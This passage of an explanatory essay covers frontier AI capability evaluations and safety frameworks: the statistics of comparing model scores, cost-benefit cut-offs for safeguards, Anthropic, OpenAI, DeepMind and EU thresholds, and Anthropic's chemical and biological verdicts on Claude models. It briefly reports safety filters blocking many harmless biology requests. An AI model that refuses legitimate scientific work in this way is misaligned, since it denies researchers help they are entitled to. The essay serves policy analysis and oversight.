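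Anthropic relied on other results as well as the ranking. It believed that Sonnet 4 was below its "rule-in threshold" on the virology tasks, and Sonnet 4's gain in the weapons-planning trial was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable. Being below a rule-in threshold means only that the tests had not shown a dangerous capability, and the trial result depends on a very lenient threshold. Sonnet 4 may well have been safe, but this evidence is much weaker than a rule-out result.

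Anthropic has since avoided the problem with at least one smaller model. In September 2026, it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, and treated Sonnet 5.5 as having reached the company's first threshold in that field. Because of those protections, the release didn't depend on showing that Sonnet 5.5 was much less capable than Opus 5.

Even which model did better can be uncertain. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. The year-old Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. The questions it answered were probably not typical of the test and may have been easier. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models answered, though in this case there might be too few of them to learn much.

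### Whether a four-point gain is real

Suppose an old model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and a new one answers 108. The scores are 50% and 54%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

The new model scored about 4 percentage points higher than the old one, but the standard error of that difference is 5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 14 points, so the new model may be a little worse than the old one or a good deal better. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4 points more than 40% of the time. Evaluators would need about 1,200 questions for a gap of this size to be statistically significant.

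*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, would require evaluators to state how large an effect their test could detect. With 200 questions and independent results, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points. Readers who knew this would give little weight to a four-point gain, and would not be much reassured if the test found no statistically significant gain.

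Evaluators can do better without writing more questions if they give both models the same ones and compare the answers question by question. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both. These tell us nothing about which model is better, and pairing removes the variation they cause. Only the questions on which the models differ matter. If b is the number that only the new model gets right, c the number that only the old model gets right, and n the total, the gain is (b − c) ÷ n and its standard error is:

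√([(b + c) ÷ n − ((b − c) ÷ n)²] ÷ n)

In each row of the following table, the old model scores 50% and the new one 54% on the same 200 questions.

| Only new model right | Only old model right | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 46 | 5.0 points | −5.8 to 13.8 points |
| 14 | 6 | 2.2 points | −0.3 to 8.3 points |
| 9 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1.0 to 7.0 points |

The first row shows what we would expect if the models' successes were unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. In the last row the models agree on 190 questions, so the same four-point gain is significant. Models from one developer often fail the same questions, so pairing will usually help. It requires no extra testing if the evaluators have kept the individual answers, but outsiders can't do it when a developer publishes only the totals.

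The margin printed beside a score may cover only part of the uncertainty. OpenAI cautions in the o3 system card that its intervals reflect variation between a model's attempts at the same problem, but not all the variation between problems. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, and that margin probably also reflects variation between runs. If we treat the test's 322 questions as a sample of all the virology questions someone might ask, the standard error could be as high as 2.8 points. This larger figure better reflects the uncertainty about the model's knowledge of virology in general, though the smaller one is enough for comparing scores on this test.

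Even a statistically significant gain may not matter. On a test with 10,000 questions, a two-point gain would be significant even without a paired analysis, yet a user might never notice it. A rise from 50% to 54% is very important if the danger starts at 52%, but changes little if it starts at 80%. We can't tell from the significance test which is true, because the test doesn't include the threshold.

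Small gains can also add up. Suppose each of five new models scores four percentage points more than the last on a 200-question test, taking the score from 50% to 70%. If evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor and don't pair the answers, none of the five gains is statistically significant, but the total gain of 20 points is more than four times its standard error. Evaluators can avoid the frog-boiling that Anthropic warned of by comparing every new model with one fixed earlier model and with the threshold itself.

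### When a comparison is good evidence

A developer can use a cheap comparison to decide when to run an expensive test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leading ones, takes this approach. A company that adopts it regards its model as safe from catastrophic risks while three conditions hold. The model must score below a chosen level of general ability, such as that of the leading models of early 2024. It must also score well below both experts and those models on low-cost tests of dangerous skills. Finally, the company must not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

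For multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, METR lists scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. METR leaves each company to choose its own threshold. If a company chose 40%, it would have to begin more intensive tests on a model that scored 45%, even though that score is far below the experts'. These tests could include giving non-experts safe practical tasks to do with and without the model. The threshold's only purpose is to start a closer investigation, so a score above it doesn't have to be proof of danger. METR's template also asks companies to forecast how much more computing power would take a model past each threshold, so that they have time to prepare.

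The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses quick tests in a similar way. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, describes lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which a developer may define by time, training compute or stage of development. Depending on the results, the developer may have to broaden its assessment or carry out a full one.

A comparison can also let a developer skip repeat tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company's policy in 2025 required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic did not repeat the full assessment, but it kept the protections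 it had applied to Opus 4. The comparison was always with the last fully assessed model, even if the company had released others since, which limited how much small improvements could add up across releases without a new assessment.

METR's template allows a company to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that evaluators have already tested. This reasoning is sound if the tests ruled out the capability in the stronger model and the new model is weaker in every way that matters to the threat. An overall ranking doesn't show that the new model is weaker in all those ways. Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7 on the VCT but higher on both long virology tasks, so which model ranks higher depends on the test.

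The inference also fails if the weaker model has special training. A small model trained on biological data might do badly on general tests and still be better than a leading chatbot at one dangerous task, so METR excludes such models from the simpler procedure. Better tools can also make the weaker model outperform the stronger one, so evaluators have to put as much effort into eliciting the weaker model's abilities as the stronger one's. A finding that depended on safeguards or restricted access does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

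Comparing scores over time can reveal trends. The best published score on the VCT rose from o3's 43.8% to GPT-5.5's 52.0% in about a year, and SecureBio plots such scores against release dates for each of its question-based tests. A developer can use a trend to estimate when models will reach a particular score and to check whether a new model scored higher or lower than expected. The developer still needs separate evidence about which score would be dangerous.

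For developers behind the frontier, the greatest risk is that the reference models change. McCaslin and colleagues allow these developers to show that a model is below a threshold by comparing it with a more capable one. This worked when the most capable models were fairly harmless, as METR's template assumes of those from early 2024. It no longer works with GPT-6 Astra as the reference, because Astra already requires strong safeguards and a weaker model may still need them. To use the argument, a company would have to compare its model with an older one that evaluators had good reason to consider safe.

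## How a finding becomes a decision

The decision to add safeguards depends on how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability, how much harm the safeguards would prevent, and what drawbacks they have. Two developers can therefore agree on the likelihood and still disagree about whether to add them.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

Let p be the probability, after testing, that a model has the capability. Safeguards cost C. If the model has the capability, they prevent an expected loss of L, and if it doesn't, they prevent nothing. On average they prevent a loss of p × L, so they are worth using when

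p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If L is twenty times C, the cut-off is 5%. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard test, a model that failed the hard test had a 13% probability of being capable, so its developer should add safeguards. A model that failed the easy test had a probability of about 2%, so its developer doesn't need to add them. But if half of all such models had been capable, a model that failed the easy test would still have a 9% probability of being capable, and its developer should add safeguards.

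The answer also depends on the stakes. If L is 100 times C, the cut-off is 1%, and even the 2% probability calls for action. If L is five times C, the cut-off is 20%, and neither failed test calls for action.

The formula depends on several assumptions. L is only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, and it already accounts for the chance that nobody tries to misuse the model. If the safeguards prevent half as much harm as the developer expected, the cut-off doubles from 5% to 10%. C covers engineering work, delay and the legitimate requests that filters block, and the formula assumes it is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. L and C must be on the same scale, so someone must decide how many blocked requests from biologists are as bad as one death. The formula also assumes that doubling the size of a loss makes it exactly twice as bad. People who think a catastrophe's irreversibility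 makes it worse, beyond the deaths it causes, should use a larger L.

The probability also has to be about right. Poor elicitation can make it far too low. In the earlier example, better elicitation alone raised it from 2% to 13%.

The formula offers only two options, but a developer can often test again before it decides. Suppose the model that failed the hard test now takes the easy one. It has a 44% chance of failing again, and a second failure would reduce the probability of danger to about 1.5%, making the safeguards unnecessary. If L is twenty times C, the chance of avoiding the cost of the safeguards makes the second test worth up to about 31% of that cost. The test is worth less if one fault, such as a broken tool, could cause both failures.

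The burden of safeguards can also fall. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters still barred work such as virology and toxicology. If blocked requests were the only drawback and the new filters protected people just as well, a cut-off of 5% would drop to 0.75%, and safeguards would be worthwhile even for the model that failed the easy test. Better filters are therefore a reason to apply them to more models. However, if some of the requests that Anthropic stopped blocking were dangerous, L has fallen too.

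### What the developers' rules and the EU code require

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to an automatic rule. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

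Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers, and that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead over competitors. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

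The table compares this policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The dates are those of the versions compared.

| | What triggers action | Who decides | What happens under uncertainty | What action follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Abilities described in words, plus a doubled rate of progress for AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed rule; they weigh the arguments and evidence | Filters, access controls and security, stronger at higher thresholds |
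| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI has applied a level's safeguards when it could not rule that level out | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds set below them | Internal governance bodies | An alert prompts a response before the level is reached | A safety case, which a governance body must accept before general release |
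| EU code (July 2025) | Risk tiers that each company defines | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office | The company must include a safety margin | The company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable; otherwise it must reduce the risk or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model |

Under all four sets of rules, the company makes the first judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

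Most triggers are described in words rather than numbers, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to advance, plausibly because of automated research, at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. That means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

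Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. If Anthropic built a model with the abilities that led OpenAI to call GPT-6 Astra "Critical", those abilities alone would not cross any of the four thresholds, although the company does restrict its models' cyber abilities.

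A developer that signs the EU code must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. But it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Such a law may unintentionally reward vagueness, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at a score of 60% than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

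### Yellow and red lines

With a single threshold, a developer has to treat a model just below it quite differently from one just above it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two lines, a yellow one for early warning and a red one for intolerable risk. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who has access. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

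The laboratory placed no model at the time above a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed threat modelling. Results can therefore still be inconclusive with a second line, but a mistake at the lower line does less harm because the response there is milder.

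The cost formula can show where such lines might go. Suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of 100. Controlled release costs 5 and prevents 80 of that loss, while suspension costs 15 and prevents all of it. Controlled release is better than routine release when 80p exceeds 5, so p must be above about 6%. Suspension prevents a further 20 for an extra cost of 10, so it is best only when 20p exceeds 10, which requires p to be above 50%.

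| Result in the earlier example | Probability of capability | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | about 2% | Routine release |
| Fails the hard test | about 13% | Controlled release |
| Passes the easy test | about 32% | Controlled release |
| Passes the hard test | about 91% | Suspension |

A developer that failed to prove its model safe would have to limit access, but it would not have to stop work until the evidence of danger was strong. Acting before danger is established is easier to defend in this system because the first response is relatively mild. But the system works only if the developer can limit access. It can't do that for a model with public weights, so the two thresholds become one.

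### How Anthropic reached its verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company has two thresholds for a model's chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. To reach it, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

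Both verdicts relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for that model, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly across the company's tests, so a different verdict on CB-1 would have been hard to justify. Anthropic had also already built the safeguards, so C was smaller than when the company first activated them in 2025, and even a low probability of danger would have justified them.

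Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5's weaknesses. It had already decided that certain weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce experts. Identifying them is more informative than reporting a low average score, because it shows something an attacking team would need that the model lacks.

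But the argument works only if the team could not make up for the model's weaknesses. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic had explained an earlier verdict on Claude Opus 5 partly by the model's habits of checking its work unproductively and overcomplicating tasks. The threat model for CB-2 includes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. They could probably tell a model to simplify a plan, though they might not recognise a subtly bad design. A weakness that would stop a model working alone may therefore matter less when skilled people are using it.

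The comparison also carried over the uncertainty about the older models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the CB-2 question was much less clear than before. The company judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If there was, say, a 15% chance that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2, then the chance for a very similar model is also about 15%, and showing that the two are alike cannot lower it.

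Much of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from tests with people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* mentions no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May on designing RNA sequences. Small human trials and a few automated tests can reveal weaknesses, but they leave a wide margin of error around a claim that a model can't replace an expert.

Anthropic had not found that Opus 5.5 had reached the CB-2 threshold, but it released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to CB-2 by applying protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses. The safeguards on Opus 5.5 appear to be at least a step in that direction. This caution makes sense if 15% is anywhere near the true probability and the cut-off is about 5%.

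The negative verdict still mattered because, for models at CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that the industry protect such models against theft by well-resourced attackers, which would probably require much stronger security.

Opus 5.5 also fell short of the AI research threshold. Anthropic found the model's research ability to be equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, but still far from enough to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Anthropic can base this verdict on a stated quantity, unlike its CB-2 verdict, but it still has to judge how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

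Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half the time the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and tested it on five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its own verdict. METR did not set out to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it. METR's evaluation is therefore useful supporting evidence, but not an independent ruling on the threshold.

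In cybersecurity, Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. It still chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass the model's filters, while it works to make them block fewer harmless requests. It made this adjustment without announcing that the model had crossed any capability threshold.

### Whether to fix the trigger in advance

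Stein-Perlman complained that developers seldom explain why their results indicate safety. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses this by asking developers for "falsification" conditions, the results that would have shown their conclusion to be wrong. It also asks whether they registered these conditions before testing, how long they had to interpret the results before release, what they expect of models in the near future, and whether anyone involved notably disagreed with the conclusion.

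For CB-2, a developer might announce before testing that it will reverse its judgement if two of five expert teams using the model produce designs that independent graders score at 7 out of 10 or higher. These thresholds could be wrong, but outsiders could argue about them before the result was known and check afterwards whether the developer had kept to them.

People find it easy to explain away a test result they don't like. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and its targets were simulated rather than real people.

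Both reasons are good, but Anthropic must have known before it ran the test that the targets were simulated. If that is enough to make a high score inconclusive, no score on this test could have shown that the model had crossed the threshold. The test may still have been worth running, because a low score would have been reassuring. If Anthropic had said beforehand that the test could only provide reassurance, readers would not have to wonder whether it would have discounted a low score for the same reason.

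Developers can also change the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects to a May 2026 update that changed the description of the novel-weapons threat. Before the update, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors". Afterward, it had to be able to substitute for scarce experts, which he calls strictly harder. The policy described the change as a revision, but the system card for Opus 4.8 called it a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research.

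Two weeks after the May update, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help. The old wording would have made it much harder to say that the model had not reached the threshold. The new wording has the advantage of specifying the team's resources, the number of comparable specialists and the severity of the weapon, and it concerns an obstacle that Anthropic considers decisive. Mowshowitz replies that attackers face many barriers that together protect the public, so a model could be dangerous without replacing a world-leading virologist. Anthropic may have improved the definition, but it did so when its models were close to the threshold, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious.

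Anthropic argues for relying on judgement because AI is developing too fast for it to say in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its own record supports this. No model could have reached its fivefold threshold for the weapons-planning trial, so a developer bound by that number would never have acted on the result. Tests also become saturated, so a score may become much less informative within months.

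A mechanical rule can also fail when there are many imperfect tests. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model. If one flag triggers action, the developer will act on about 40% of safe models. If the developer acts only when all ten tests flag a model, and each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, it will miss about 65% of dangerous models. An expert who understands the tests can give more weight to the better ones and notice when two of them measure the same thing.

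However, a rule set in advance can also combine tests. If four flags out of ten trigger action, the developer in this example will act on only about 0.1% of safe models and will miss almost no dangerous ones. Real tests are less independent than the example assumes, so the true error rates would be higher. The example shows only that a numerical rule is still possible with many imperfect tests.

The fivefold threshold also supports the other side. Ho and Berg could question the number because Anthropic had published it. Experts make mistakes of this kind too, but if the company had said only that its experts did not consider the improvement large enough, nobody outside could have found the mistake. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are fully saturated and that the company is "going on vibes", with no sign of a fix. A developer may have only judgement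 left at that point, but that is a poor reason not to build a harder test.

A threshold score works best when it sets the default rather than the final decision. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that the test was faulty and someone outside the product team agrees. A score below the threshold doesn't prove that the model is safe, and experts can still add safeguards based on what they saw in the transcripts. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have called its manipulation test inconclusive, but it would have applied the safeguards while it built a better test.

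Few companies have written rules of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, partly on whether they required a measurable level of protection once risk reached a measurable level. Scores across 65 criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. A company that adopted all the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so a large part of the weakness was not due to immature science.

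These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how they behave, and they depend on the assessors' judgement about what belongs in a framework. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite. The assessment found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell such changes from legitimate ones without a record. Anthropic now commits to publishing each new version of its policy with a log of the differences, which let Mowshowitz compare the policy's description of the May change with the system card's.

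### Who should set the tolerable risk

Even a perfect numerical trigger would not settle who chooses the number. The probability that a model is dangerous is a question of fact, and the model's developer is often best placed to estimate it. But the ratio of C to L depends on how much risk to the public is acceptable in exchange for the model's benefits. The developer has no special expertise on that question and has a financial interest in the answer.

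A developer that never states how much risk it will tolerate still sets a tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then have little to examine.

The developer's conflict of interest raises its cut-off. Suppose that for society L is twenty times C, but the developer pays all of C and would suffer only a quarter of L, because most of the victims would be strangers who could not recover their losses from it. For the developer, L is then only five times C, so its cut-off is 20% instead of 5%. It would therefore release without safeguards the model that failed the hard test, even though that model has a 13% probability of being dangerous.

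Competition has the same effect. If there is a 75% chance that a rival will offer attackers the same capability without safeguards, one developer's safeguards prevent only a quarter as much harm, so its cut-off also rises from 5% to 20%. Several developers could each reason this way and leave off their safeguards, even though they could prevent the whole loss if they all acted. Some companies' frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, and the December 2025 assessment warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

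Anthropic makes much the same argument about competition and concludes, unusually for a company writing its own rules, that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant developers. They would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review these cases under voluntary agreements.

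Anthropic's external review is more limited. The company must obtain one when a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release. About once a year, a separate review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

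One can reasonably object to handing the decision to a government. Regulators know less about the models than the people who build them, they may take months to update a rule, and a badly chosen threshold would bind every company at once. Political leaders can also have their own reasons to want fast development. These objections are strongest against a regulator that writes the tests itself, and much weaker against one that sets the tolerable risk and leaves developers to show, using the best tests available at the time, that their models stay below it.

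Regulators have limited risk in aviation and nuclear power for decades, but they could learn from accidents and long operating records. An AI regulator would have to rely much more on estimates, most of them from the companies it supervises. It could set the limit at a 5% risk and still be misled by a developer that reported 2% when the evidence supported 13%. To prevent that, it would need its own access to the models and enough time and skill to repeat the most important tests.
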